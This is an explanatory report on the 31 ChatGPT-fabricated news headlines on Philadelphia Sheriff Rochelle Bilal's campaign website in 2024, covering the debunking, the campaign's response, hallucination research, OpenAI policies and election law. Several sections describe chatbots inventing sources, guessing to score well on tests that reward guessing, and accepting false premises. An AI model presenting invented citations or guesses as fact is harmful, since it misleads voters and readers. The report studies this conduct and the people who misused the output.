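# The ChatGPT-fabricated news headlines on Philadelphia Sheriff Rochelle Bilal's campaign website (2024)

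## What did the campaign website claim, and how was it shown to be false?

In early February 2024, the campaign website of Rochelle Bilal, Philadelphia's elected sheriff, listed 31 flattering news headlines, each with the name of a local news outlet and a publication date. None of the outlets could find the stories. William Bender exposed the list on Monday 5 February in the Philadelphia Inquirer article *Did Philadelphia Sheriff Rochelle Bilal's campaign make up dozens of false news stories?* The same day, the campaign announced that an outside consultant had produced the headlines with ChatGPT, and it took the page down. ChatGPT is an OpenAI chatbot that writes replies to a user's typed requests, called prompts. It runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. These models sometimes present false content as fact, such as a reference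 to a source that does not exist. This is usually called a hallucination.

Bilal spent 27 years in the Philadelphia Police Department, retired in 2013 and once led the Guardian Civic League, an organisation of serving and retired law enforcement officers, according to the Philadelphia Sheriff's Office's *About Sheriff Rochelle Bilal*. In 2019 she ran for sheriff as a reformer. She won the May Democratic primary with 41.1% of the vote to 27.3% for the incumbent, Jewell Williams, according to Ballotpedia's *Rochelle Bilal*, and had no opponent in November, according to CBS News' *Rochelle Bilal Becomes Philadelphia's First Female Sheriff*. She won a second term in November 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *With Each New Sheriff, Same Old Problems* (2024) describes several problems in her first term. Five weeks after taking office she fired her chief financial officer, who had raised questions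 about "slush fund" spending; he and two other employees sued, and the city settled for about $1 million. Sales of tax-delinquent property stopped in April 2021 in a dispute over a no-bid contract and had not resumed three years later. In 2023 the city's ethics board fined her second-in-command for working on the side as a defence lawyer. Bilal was still sheriff in November 2026, when a former police lieutenant announced a run against her in the 2027 election, according to PhillyVoice's *Former police lieutenant to run against embattled Philly Sheriff Rochelle Bilal* (2026).

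The Philadelphia Sheriff's Office guards the courts, moves prisoners, serves warrants and auctions property to pay off mortgage and tax debts, but it does not run the city's police force. Before the pandemic it handled at least 4,200 new foreclosures and 4,000 tax sales a year, according to the Philadelphia City Controller's *Performance Audit of the Philadelphia Sheriff's Office Custodial Accounts* (2022). The Committee of Seventy's *40 Years of Corruption, Mismanagement, and Scandal in the Philadelphia Sheriff's Office* explains that state law requires the sheriff to give notice of the sales in at least one general newspaper and one legal publication, which costs millions of dollars a year. This makes the sheriff a major customer of the newspapers that report on the office.

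### The Record of Accomplishments page

The campaign titled the page "Record of Accomplishments" and told visitors that it showed what Bilal had achieved in office. *We can't read all about it* (Hoffman, 2024), the Inquirer's morning newsletter for 5 February, described dozens of positive headlines with the logos of outlets such as the Inquirer, the television stations NBC10 and CBS3, and the public broadcaster WHYY. The headlines covered Bilal's election, police reform, free gun locks, a halt to evictions during the pandemic, advice for survivors of domestic abuse, and joint work with the district attorney. Bender wrote that most of them looked believable at first glance and that some were loosely connected to real coverage.

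KYW Newsradio's *Philadelphia's sheriff removes dozens of AI-generated fake news stories from campaign website* describes an archived version of the site, in which the fabricated headlines appeared among a few links to genuine press releases from the sheriff's office. The station could not establish when the campaign had posted the headlines or how long they had been public, so it is unclear whether voters could have read them before the November 2023 election. The campaign's home page from April 2024 does not help date them, because it carried no list of headlines, though it still asked visitors to support Rochelle Bilal for re-election five months after she had won.

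The page on the campaign website was almost certainly a bare list of headlines, and there is no sign that the site ever carried the text of any articles. Bender, Hoffman and KYW Newsradio all describe headlines with outlets attached, and none of them quotes body text or mentions opening an article. Much of the coverage nevertheless refers to fake "stories", which suggests 31 invented articles. Dale and Swenson (2024), in *Philadelphia sheriff caught posting over 30 fake news stories generated by ChatGPT*, an Associated Press report, wrote that the campaign had removed more than 30 stories, and the campaign itself referred to "fake news articles". ChatGPT may also have written article text for the consultant, but if so, it seems never to have been made public.

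The list attributed twelve of its 31 headlines to NBC10, five to WHYY and four to the Inquirer. Reports differ on where the other ten belong. Dale and Swenson name the broadcasters on the list as WHYY, WCAU and KYW, while NBC10's version of their report, *Philly Sheriff's Office takes down fake AI-generated 'news' headlines*, names NBC10, WHYY and CBS3. These two lists agree, since WCAU and KYW are the call signs of NBC10 and CBS3. But KYW Newsradio, a separate radio station, counted three of the headlines as its own. If it was right, CBS3 had seven. If the page simply had "KYW" beside those three, either newsroom could have taken them for its own, and the published accounts do not show which outlet was meant.

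### Checking the headlines

Showing that a story never ran is harder than showing that one did, so The Inquirer asked each outlet to search its own archive, then compared particular headlines with the closest real coverage. Three of those comparisons are detailed enough for a reader to follow, and their results differed.

One headline, attributed to WHYY and dated 16 March 2020, read "Philly Sheriff's Office Announces Temporary Halt to Evictions Amid Coronavirus Outbreak". WHYY had published a similar story a day earlier, *Philadelphia halts evictions as coronavirus bears down*, which reported that the city's municipal courts would carry out no evictions for two weeks, starting on Monday 16 March. The courts made this decision themselves, and it took effect four days after a city councilmember, Helen Gym, had proposed a moratorium. The article's text mentions neither Bilal nor her office.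 The fabricated headline matched a real event and its date, but credited the sheriff instead of the courts. A copy republished by WITF (2020) under the same title does mention the sheriff, in a photo caption that reads "The Philadelphia Sheriff enforces an eviction order."

The debunking of the gun-lock headline contains a mistake. NBC10's spokesperson, Diana Torralvo, told Bender that the station had one similar video, about the sheriff's office handing out free gun locks, but that it dated from 2016, before Bilal took office. She may have meant NBC10's *Putting a Lock on Guns*, an undated interview with Bilal's predecessor. But the station also has a video from Bilal's second month in the job, which Torralvo's team evidently missed. In NBC10's *Philly Sheriff's Office Passes Out Gun Locks in City Neighborhood* (2020), a reporter accompanied officials as they gave out locks on Valentine's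 Day, 14 February.

The 2020 video does not make the campaign's headline genuine. NBC10 reported that the headline included Bilal's name, which the video's title does not, and the campaign never cited the video as its source. The video does show that a newsroom can search its archive in good faith and miss a relevant item, so a failed search is strong evidence, but not proof, that a story never ran. The video was also real, favourable coverage that the campaign could have linked to but did not. The station's other similar stories matched the campaign's list less closely. It had run several reports on halted evictions, but none mentioned the sheriff. It had also run a May 2019 segment on Bilal's primary victory, but the campaign's list gave a different headline and a November date.

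The third example was a headline that the list attributed to the Inquirer on 29 January 2020, about three weeks into Bilal's first term: "Philly sheriff's office to digitize sheriff sale process, reduce confusion and fraud". The Inquirer found no such article in its archive, and no other article about Bilal or her office on or around that date. Evan Benn, a spokesperson for the paper, told the Associated Press that the archive held none of the four headlines attributed to it.

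Bender also checked three headlines with a source outside the newsrooms, the office of District Attorney Larry Krasner. The headlines described crime-fighting partnerships in mid-2021 between Krasner and Bilal. Krasner's spokesperson, Jane Roh, searched the office's email and web archives and found no matching press release, announcement or news clip. Unlike the other checks, this one bears on whether the events took place as well as whether anyone reported them. Offices do cooperate without issuing press releases, though, so the result is evidence against the three headlines but does not quite disprove the partnerships.

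The Inquirer investigated the headlines and was also one of the outlets whose name the campaign had misused. That gave it direct access to one of the archives in question, but also a grievance. This double role does little to weaken its findings, because 27 of the 31 headlines were attributed to other outlets, which gave their own answers.

### From the first questions to the removal

The whole exchange took five days. The Inquirer emailed the campaign for comment on Thursday 1 February 2024 and got no answer. It also approached Bilal, who did not respond, and her spokesperson, Teresa Lundy, who referred the questions to Bilal's campaign manager and then said she could not identify that person. (Two years later, in a report on the office's recruitment advertising, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called Lundy herself Bilal's "former campaign manager". The phrase does not settle who held the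 job in February 2024.)

By Friday morning the link to the headlines had disappeared from the campaign's main site. That afternoon the campaign put all 31 back, with a new note at the bottom headed "Public Disclaimer". The campaign wrote that it tried to keep its information current and correct, but that it made "no representations or warranties of any kind, express or implied" about the completeness, accuracy or reliability of anything on the site. The note used stock legal language and did not mention that anyone had questioned the headlines or that they were false.

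Someone took the link down within a day of the newspaper's email, which suggests that they had read the email. A few minutes with a search engine would have shown that the stories could not be found. The campaign restored them anyway that Friday afternoon and disclaimed responsibility for their accuracy, which is hard to explain as an innocent oversight.

Bender's article appeared on Monday morning, 5 February, and already included the theory that a campaign staffer had used an AI chatbot. The Associated Press and the New York Post picked up the story the same day, and the campaign issued a statement. By Monday afternoon the link led to a "page not found" message, according to *The Philly sheriff's good news headlines*, a follow-up in Bender's paper, The Philadelphia Inquirer.

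### The campaign's statement

The unsigned statement came from Bilal's campaign committee, Friends of Rochelle Bilal (2024). The committee wrote that, after a review, it had determined that an outside consultant for the re-election campaign had used ChatGPT "in support of initiatives that were in-fact completed" by the sheriff's office under Bilal. According to the committee, the campaign gave the consultant talking points, which were entered into ChatGPT, and ChatGPT "generated fake news articles" to support them. The committee added that many researchers had written about ChatGPT's tendency to create non-existent sources. It did not name the consultant or the campaign manager, and it did not respond when the Inquirer asked for both names.

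The committee then wrote that Bilal had received plenty of good press and linked to two examples, a "Hometown Heroes" segment on the television station WPVI and an interview on Fox 29. Both dated from 2021, and neither station was on the fabricated list. The committee regretted that ChatGPT "did not provide a link" to stories like these. It said the campaign had taken the page down because Bilal "continues to stand on integrity", and that everything on the website apart from the news references was accurate.

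That last claim holds for some items but not obviously for others. The gun locks are real. The evidence includes NBC10's video, the Philadelphia Sheriff's Office's own account in *Sheriff Rochelle Bilal Celebrates First Year of Results and Service*, and Bullock (2023), a state legislator who described walking a North Philadelphia block with Bilal and a police captain to hand out 100 of them. WHYY's report credits the courts with the halt to evictions, although the sheriff's office may have made its own announcement. The district attorney's office could find no record of the claimed partnerships with the district attorney. The campaign could have listed evidence for each of its 31 accomplishments to show that they were genuine, but it did not.

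The rest of the statement, about half, concerned the Inquirer. The committee accused the paper of "an unrelenting campaign to produce negative stories" about Bilal and wrote that its reporters were now "making it personal". It claimed that the sheriff's office had refuted all of the paper's reports on the office's official website, and it linked to three of these responses: one to an article by Bender shortly before the general election, one about the office's budget and one about missing weapons. The committee also alleged a conflict of interest, writing that the sheriff's office had cut more than $4 million in advertising it used to buy from the Inquirer to promote sheriff's sales, and that the paper never mentioned this in its reporting.

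The complaint about disclosure has some merit, because readers could fairly have wanted to know about the advertising, and neither of the two news articles of 5 February mentions it. The statement gave no period for the $4 million, and Bilal (2026), in *Six Years of Chaos*, later put the loss at more than $5 million a year. Sums of that order are plausible, since the sheriff's whole advertising programme cost nearly $8 million a year in 2019, when Bilal criticised it as a candidate, according to WHYY's *Retribution*. The paper had aired the subject before Bilal took office, in an opinion piece (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018) that accused it of taking tens of millions of dollars in sheriff's sale advertising.

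The lost revenue has no bearing on what the Inquirer found on Bilal's website, though it might explain why the paper looked so closely. NBC10 and WHYY had searched their own archives for the headlines and found none, and KYW Newsradio, which was not involved in the dispute, called the headlines under its name bogus. The committee had also conceded the point in the second sentence of the same statement.

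## Did ChatGPT invent the headlines, as the campaign said?

ChatGPT probably wrote the headlines, although the campaign has never published proof. The campaign committee said a consultant gave the chatbot talking points and it returned fake news articles. This is plausible because chatbots of the time were well known for inventing sources. But the committee gave this explanation only after The Philadelphia Inquirer had suggested that morning that a chatbot might be responsible, so the campaign could have borrowed the idea. The explanation also doesn't address why the campaign put the headlines back online after a reporter had asked about them.

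### How a chatbot can produce a story that never ran

Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across an enormous amount of text. The model does not keep a library of articles to search. Mathew Hillier, who wrote the Macquarie University (2023) article that the campaign cited, compares training to compression that loses detail. The model keeps general patterns but loses many specifics, and it fills the gaps with whatever is most plausible.

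The following illustration is made up. It uses neither the consultant's prompt, which nobody has published, nor any of the 31 headlines.

1. A user types that the sheriff's office has handed out free gun locks, and asks for news coverage of this with outlets and dates. A list of headlines is the likeliest text to follow such a request, so the model starts one.
2. The model builds a headline word by word. Local headlines about giveaways follow a familiar pattern and the prompt supplies the subject, so it might produce "Philly Sheriff's Office Offers Free Gun Locks to Families".
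3. An outlet's name comes next. NBC10 appears in a great deal of text about Philadelphia news, which makes it a likely choice whether or not the station covered the event.
4. The entry still needs a date. Any day in the sheriff's term would fit, and the model might produce "June 12, 2020".

The program never checks whether NBC10 ran that story on that day. The station has covered gun-lock giveaways by the sheriff's office, so the invented entry would resemble real coverage but still be false.

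*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical account of such errors. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper considers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no general pattern can predict. When the researchers asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, and to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. They prove that after the first stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. This is because the share of facts seen once indicates how many others the model has never seen, and a model that imitates its training text will supply dates for those too. The date a local station ran a particular item looks like a fact of this kind, although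 the paper does not discuss news headlines.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often discourages this because developers want high scores on tests that reward guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. With a nine-point penalty, a guess is worth making only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

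### Evidence for the campaign's explanation

The Macquarie article does support the campaign's general point about ChatGPT. On 8 February 2023, Hillier asked the chatbot for advice on designing high-school science lessons, backed by at least five research papers, and for a critique that cited at least one more. ChatGPT supplied six references, and five were fake. One fake named a real journal and the right volume for the year, but Hillier could not find the title or the pair of authors. The Bilal list similarly attaches real outlets and plausible dates to stories that do not exist.

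The article does less to excuse the campaign. Hillier calls the fake references a trap for unwary users, tells readers to check every detail, and notes that ChatGPT was "upfront about the need to check its output". He had explicitly asked for real research papers, whereas the campaign never said its consultant had asked for real news stories.

Larger tests found the same problem. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had two versions of the chatbot write short literature reviews on 42 topics in April 2023, then searched for all 636 works cited. GPT-3.5, the free version, had invented 55% of its citations, and GPT-4, which cost $20 a month, 18%. For journal articles alone, the figures were 73% and 18%. Only 2% of the invented articles were attributed to an invented journal.

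ChatGPT invented news stories too. In 2023 it included a law professor in a list of scholars accused of sexual harassment and cited a March 2018 Washington Post article that did not exist, according to Marketplace. UTS's *A ‘hallucinating’ research assistant?* describes a made-up Guardian article so convincing that its supposed author wondered whether they had written it and forgotten. GPT-4 gave a higher proportion of false citations on niche topics, according to Joy Buchanan's *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations*, and a city sheriff's community events are a niche topic.

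Two lawyers had to apologise to a federal judge in Manhattan in 2023 after they used ChatGPT to look for precedents and did not immediately notice that it had made some up, according to WHYY's *Philly sheriff’s campaign takes down bogus ‘news’ stories posted to site*. A campaign consultant could have made the same mistake.

Some of the headlines, such as the WHYY headline about evictions, are close to real events. This fits a chatbot working from talking points about the sheriff's record, but it is limited evidence that ChatGPT wrote them, because a person inventing headlines from the same talking points would also come close to real events.

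The dates are also weak evidence that ChatGPT invented the headlines. Hillier wrote that ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021, and all the headline dates the Inquirer reported fall between November 2019 and mid-2021. A page about Bilal's whole first term might be expected to include something from 2022 or 2023. But the Inquirer gave dates for only a handful of the 31 headlines, so this may be coincidence. The archived copy that KYW Newsradio described would allow a proper check of the dates.

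### Three ways it could have happened

The committee mentioned an "AI prompt" but did not publish the prompt, the chat log or the talking points. It also did not name the consultant, or say which version of ChatGPT the consultant had used or when the campaign posted the list. Without these details, at least three explanations are possible, and they imply very different degrees of blame.

The consultant may have asked ChatGPT for real coverage and received invented headlines. The committee's complaint that ChatGPT "did not provide a link" to genuine stories is slight evidence for this. It is the most forgivable explanation, though the consultant would still have been careless not to check.

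Alternatively, the consultant may have asked ChatGPT to make up favourable headlines, in which case hallucination had little to do with it. Such a request need not have been meant to deceive, since web designers often fill draft pages with placeholder text and someone could have published a draft by mistake. The committee said ChatGPT "generated fake news articles to support the initiatives", which fits a request for invented headlines about as well as a request for real ones.

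All 31 headlines were false, which is slight evidence that the consultant asked for invented ones. Suppose instead that the consultant asked for real stories and that each had a 73% chance of being fake, the rate Walters and Wilder found for journal articles from GPT-3.5. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 31 being fake would be about 1 in 17,000. This calculation is rough, because errors in a single chat are not independent and local news is more obscure than the subjects Walters and Wilder chose. If each story had a 95% chance of being fake, 31 fakes would be unsurprising, with a chance of about 1 in 5.

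The version of ChatGPT also matters. The Reuters Institute's *‘I’m unable to’* tested a paid, web-connected version between 24 January and 9 February 2024, the same weeks as the Bilal affair, by asking it for the top five headlines from named news sites. For American sites, ChatGPT returned something resembling news only 24% of the time. Across the seven countries checked closely, most of the headlines it gave referred to real stories, and none was a convincing invention. So a consultant who used that version to find real coverage would have been unlikely to get 31 fakes. But the free version had no web access, and asking for today's headlines differs from asking for old stories that support a talking point.

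A person may also have edited the output, whatever the consultant had asked for. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that it was unclear where the dates had come from or how the headlines got the names of real outlets. If ChatGPT wrote only the headlines and a person added the outlets and dates, that person was responsible for the most serious part of the fabrication. Someone did some work on the page by hand. Hoffman described outlets' logos beside the headlines, which a chatbot's text reply would not normally include, and KYW Newsradio found genuine links to press releases among the fakes. If the fabricated headlines had no links, whoever assembled the page could have noticed the difference.

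The chat log would settle most of this question by showing whether the consultant asked ChatGPT to find stories or to write them, and whether its reply already included the outlets and dates. It might also show a warning that someone later deleted. In Walters and Wilder's test, one of the papers written by GPT-3.5 included a note that its references were samples, not actual sources. The website's editing history could show who posted the list and when, and emails could show what the consultant told the campaign. Typing the talking points into ChatGPT today would prove little, because OpenAI has changed the models since and the same prompt can produce different answers.

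If ChatGPT made up the headlines, the list was written between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 1 February 2024, when the Inquirer asked about the list. The eviction headline dated 16 March 2020 would then have been written at least 32 months after that date. This dating relies entirely on the campaign's explanation, and the list could be older if a person made up the headlines.

### Why the disclaimer matters

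Whatever the consultant typed into ChatGPT, the campaign itself put the list back online on the Friday, a day after the Inquirer's questions. An unchecked chatbot reply could explain the original posting, but not the decision to repost the list.

The campaign may not have finished its review by Friday, and whoever restored the page may have believed that the stories were real. But the link was already down, and leaving it down over the weekend would have done the campaign almost no harm. If staff believed the stories were real, they could have sent the reporter a copy of one. Instead, they added the disclaimer, which suggests they had at least some doubt about the list. That doubt is a reason to treat the case as more than a software error, and researchers at Google DeepMind later classed it as misuse of AI.

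### Would a chatbot do this today?

Chatbots now invent sources less often, mainly because many of them search the web before they answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search switched on over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, typically asked within a day of publication. The best four chatbots answered more than 90% correctly, and GPT-5 answered 85% correctly. Accuracy fell by 31–46% when the researchers switched search off. Most errors came from finding the wrong source or none, not from misreading the right one.

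The chatbots' accuracy fell sharply, to between 19% and 70%, when a question contained a subtle false assumption, and the most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Someone who gives a chatbot political talking points may introduce such an assumption. For example, a request for coverage of how the sheriff halted evictions assumes that the sheriff made the decision, but WHYY had credited the courts.

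Suzgun and colleagues mostly measured whether answers were right. Tests of the sources chatbots cite are less encouraging. In September 2025, the journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy asked seven chatbots each morning for the day's five most important stories in Québec, with a link to each. Only 37% of the 839 responses included a complete, legitimate link, according to J-Source's *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month*. Google's Gemini attributed a story about a school bus strike to fake-example.ca, a news outlet it had made up.

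ChatGPT now invents academic references less often. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that the chatbot fabricated 195 of 2,736 references, or about 7%, in answers about orthopaedic guidelines, though fewer than half of the citations were correct in every detail. Walters and Wilder measured a fabrication rate of 55% for GPT-3.5, but they used different prompts and subjects, so the comparison is inexact.

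A chatbot can also cite a real page that is a poor source. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, checked 168 election answers from seven chatbots in an audit published in September 2026. It found that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site designed to look like local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026).

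### The Inquirer's own invented books

In May 2025, fifteen months after exposing Bilal's list, the Inquirer published a summer reading list that credited nonexistent books to real authors, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. The Chicago Sun-Times ran it too. The OECD's *Major Newspapers Publish AI-Generated Fake Book List*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, collects press reports on how this happened. A freelance writer had used a chatbot to produce the list, which went into a supplement that the media company Hearst supplied to newspapers, and the papers published it without catching the errors. The database's summaries are AI-generated, but the headlines of the reports they cover support the main points, including Hearst's role.

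The reading list makes the campaign's account of the original posting easier to believe. A large media company and two newspapers let through a contractor's unchecked list, so a small campaign could plausibly have done the same. But the Sun-Times apologised to its readers soon after the invented books were discovered, while Bilal's campaign first responded to questions about its headlines by taking them down and putting them back.

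## Did the headlines break any rule, and was anyone held responsible?

The headlines probably broke OpenAI's rules for using ChatGPT. No law on AI in elections applied in Philadelphia, because neither Congress nor Pennsylvania had passed one. A case under older laws, such as those on defamation and trademarks, would have been weak at best. Nobody appears to have filed a complaint or paid a fine, and the consultant's name has never become public.

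### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI barred people from sharing its products' output to scam or mislead others, according to an Associated Press report carried by WHYY. The company also barred them from using its systems to build applications for political campaigning or lobbying, but the reporters knew of no evidence that anyone had done so here.

OpenAI had revised its policy on 10 January 2024, less than four weeks before the Inquirer's article. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes three lists of prohibitions: one for all users, one for developers who build on OpenAI's models and one for people who offer custom chatbots in its store. In a statement on elections five days later, OpenAI (2024) described the campaigning rule as a ban on building applications and said the ban would stay until the company knew more about how well its tools could persuade individuals.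 If the rule covered only building applications, a consultant who typed talking points into ordinary ChatGPT did not break it. The Mozilla Foundation read the rule more broadly. Its researchers made personalised campaign advertisements with a standard ChatGPT Plus subscription in about five minutes and concluded that OpenAI was not enforcing its policy.

The January policy may also be the wrong one to apply, because the consultant was working for a re-election campaign that ended in November 2023 and may well have made the list under earlier rules. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes a March 2023 version that banned political campaigning by anyone except grassroots advocacy groups. The ban included producing campaign material in high volumes. A sitting sheriff's re-election committee does not seem to be a grassroots advocacy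 group, so the 2023 rules fit this case better than the 2024 ones, although 31 headlines may not count as a high volume.

The rule against misleading people is a bigger problem for the campaign. An honest mistake might excuse posting the list the first time, but not restoring it on 2 February 2024, when the January policy was in force. The committee could still argue that OpenAI's terms bind only the account holder, who was presumably the consultant.

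OpenAI did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, and there is no sign that it later commented on the headlines or closed the consultant's account. The company updated its election statement in May, October and November 2024 without mentioning Bilal. In the last update, it estimated that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates and President Biden in the month before election day. A request for headlines about a sheriff's gun locks would have been much harder to catch, because it looks like ordinary publicity work and OpenAI cannot see where a user pastes the answer.

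A breach would be easier to establish under today's rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban both deceit and political campaigning on its services. A help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning as creating or distributing "scaled" messages for or against a candidate. A campaign may still use ChatGPT to brainstorm slogans or draft a speech for a person to deliver, but not to create fake endorsements, testimonials or letters from voters. The examples don't include invented news coverage, but OpenAI calls them non-exhaustive, and a false headline credited to a trusted broadcaster serves much the same purpose as a false endorsement.

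### Election law

No federal law covered AI in campaign material in February 2024, and the main bills since then would not have applied to Bilal's page. In May 2024 OpenAI endorsed a Senate bill against deceptive AI-generated audio, images and video of candidates for federal office, but Bilal's list was text and she held a city office. The U.S. Congress' *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in the House in July, would require a notice on political advertisements that use AI-generated images, audio or video, but not on those that use only AI-generated text.

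Congresswoman Shontel Brown's Securing Elections from AI Deception Act comes closer in one respect. The Benton Institute's *Rep Shontel Brown Introduces Legislation to Protect Elections from AI Deception* describes an earlier version that applied to federal, state and local elections, which would include a race for sheriff. But the October 2026 proposal would require labels on simulated or altered video or audio of candidates, according to Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*. A list of headlines is neither video nor audio. The earlier version also prohibited using AI to defraud people of their right to vote, which would most naturally cover lies about when, where or how to vote, and none of the reported headlines concerned voting. This bill would therefore probably not have covered the page either.

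Congress may return to the subject soon. Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026) reports that Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for federal elections, said regulating AI in campaigns would "absolutely" be a priority.

States have moved faster, with 26 passing laws on deceptive or harmful AI election content between 2019 and 2025, according to Gueorguieva and colleagues. Most of these laws target "materially deceptive" content, which states define differently. Under Oregon's definition, a reasonable person must get a materially different impression from the altered image, audio or video than from the original. That test would not work for a fabricated headline, which has no original. Wisconsin's law is less tied to deception and concerns communications meant to influence an election, though it may not cover text. The researchers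 note that a lack of litigation has left the reach of these laws uncertain.

Timing would have been another obstacle. Most of the state laws apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election, and the Inquirer exposed the list three months after Bilal won. Under a 90-day rule, a prosecutor would have had to show that the list was online between 9 August and the vote on 7 November 2023, or in the 90 days before the May primary. Nobody has established when the campaign posted the list.

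Pennsylvania had no such law in 2024. A proposed ban was then in a House committee, with a companion bill in the Senate, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Merski bill would ban misuse of artificial intelligence in campaigns*. Legislators had already raised free-speech objections to a 2021 bill against deepfakes in political advertising, according to News From The States. (A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not.) The state passed a digital forgery law in 2025, but its sponsors aimed it at impersonation and scams, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law, Protecting Pennsylvanians from AI Scams*.

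A separate election measure, House Bill 811, passed the state House unanimously in June 2025. WITF (2025) reported that it would make campaigns disclose deepfakes that mimic a candidate's appearance or voice, with fines of up to $15,000 a day in municipal races and $250,000 a day in federal ones. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the requirement would cover advertisements in the 90 days before an election. The bill had not become law when Spotlight PA (2026) discussed it in March 2026. BillTrack50 listed it in a Senate committee, and there is no sign that the Senate has passed it since.

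House Bill 811 does not appear to cover a page like Bilal's. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Pennsylvania 2025 HB811 Amended* (2025) includes text in its definition of "synthetic content". However, a campaign is liable only if it knowingly and intentionally distributes an advertisement that contains a deepfake, and a headline about Bilal does not imitate her face or voice. The bill is also meant to address the misrepresentation of candidates, whereas Bilal's page misrepresented newsrooms to benefit a candidate.

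### Free speech, defamation and trademarks

No court has considered the headlines, so any view of how more general laws apply to them is an inference.

The First Amendment protects much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. A plurality of the justices rejected the idea that a statement loses protection just because it is false. Courts are especially wary of laws that restrict political speech, and in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive AI election content for this reason.

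Merski, the sponsor of the 2024 Pennsylvania bill, argued that free-speech protection does not cover fraud. That is correct, but fraud normally requires a victim who relied on the lie and lost money or property. A voter who believed the headlines would have lost neither. A donor who gave to the campaign because of them might have a better claim, but no such donor has come forward.

Defamation law covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. Bilal's campaign had faced a more typical defamation complaint in May 2023, before the Democratic primary, after it called her opponent Michael Untermeyer a "self-proclaimed money laundering expert" on Facebook. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sheriff Rochelle Bilal warned to ‘cease and desist’* reports that his lawyer, Lee Herman, called the campaign's claims "inaccurate and defamatory" and demanded that Bilal delete them. Herman said Untermeyer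 had gained this expertise as a prosecutor in the state attorney general's office. A lawyer for Alexandra Hunt, a candidate for city controller, demanded a retraction of a separate claim that Untermeyer was funding Hunt's efforts.

The fabricated headlines praised Bilal and, as far as the published examples show, attacked nobody. A newsroom could argue that they made it look like a publicist for the sheriff, but that complaint is much weaker than Untermeyer's. US courts might also treat an established news organisation as a public figure, which would require it to prove that the campaign knew the headlines were false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

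Herman had warned Bilal that Untermeyer might seek to examine the campaign's emails, text messages and other records about the claims. A lawsuit over the headlines could have given someone similar access to the chat log and the consultant's name, but there was no obvious plaintiff.

The outlets' best legal claim probably concerned their names and logos. Trademark law can stop one organisation from using another's name in a way that falsely suggests approval. But it deals mainly with commerce, and courts have disagreed about how far it applies to political campaigning. The most likely remedy would have been a court order to stop using the names and logos, but the campaign had already removed the page by the afternoon of 5 February. None of the outlets appears to have taken legal action.

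### Who was to blame?

Mike Nellis, the founder of an AI campaign tool called Quiller, blamed the consultant. He told the Associated Press that this use of AI was "completely irresponsible" and "straight up lying". He also said that OpenAI was responsible for enforcing its own policies, and called for local, state and federal regulation. Nellis sells AI to political campaigns, so he had a commercial reason to blame a careless user and a rival's lax enforcement instead of the technology in general. Calling it lying also assumes that the consultant knew the headlines were false, which nobody has shown.

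The campaign committee blamed ChatGPT, which may have invented the headlines but did not put them on the website. The consultant passed on the text, either without checking it or while knowing it was false, and the campaign published it under the sheriff's name. The campaign is more responsible than the consultant because it decided to restore the list. Both are more responsible than OpenAI, which could have enforced its rules better but had no part in publishing the page.

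Neither the campaign nor the consultant seems to have faced any formal consequence. There is no public sign of a complaint to an election or ethics authority, a fine, a lawsuit or a criminal investigation over the headlines. The campaign did not announce that it had dismissed the consultant or asked for a refund. By contrast, federal regulators later fined a different consultant millions of dollars for robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice in January 2024.

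Better financial disclosure might have helped identify the consultant. Gueorguieva and colleagues propose that campaigns itemise their spending on AI and state what they used it for. They point out that candidates may not know when the designers and consultants they hire use AI. Unlike the laws on deepfakes, such a requirement could cover text as easily as video. But someone who used the free version of ChatGPT would have no payment to report.

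Bilal's legal troubles in late 2026 concern her office's property auctions, not the headlines. Buyers had waited a year or longer for their deeds, and the office blamed an unnamed former staffer for not telling the sheriff about the backlog, according to *After six years of chaos in Philly Sheriff's Office* (Bender and Briggs, 2026). *Judge holds Philly Sheriff Rochelle Bilal in contempt of court* (Bender and Briggs, 2026) reports that on 25 November Judge Paula Patrick held Bilal in civil contempt and indirect criminal contempt for withholding financial records. Patrick also ordered an outside forensic audit after learning that the office had failed to distribute at least $20 million from the sales. City Council had authorised its own hearings two weeks earlier. In the 2027 election Bilal may face Jennifer Vrana, a former police lieutenant who has declared her candidacy, and George Morse,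 a deputy sergeant in Bilal's office who has hinted at a run, according to PhillyVoice.

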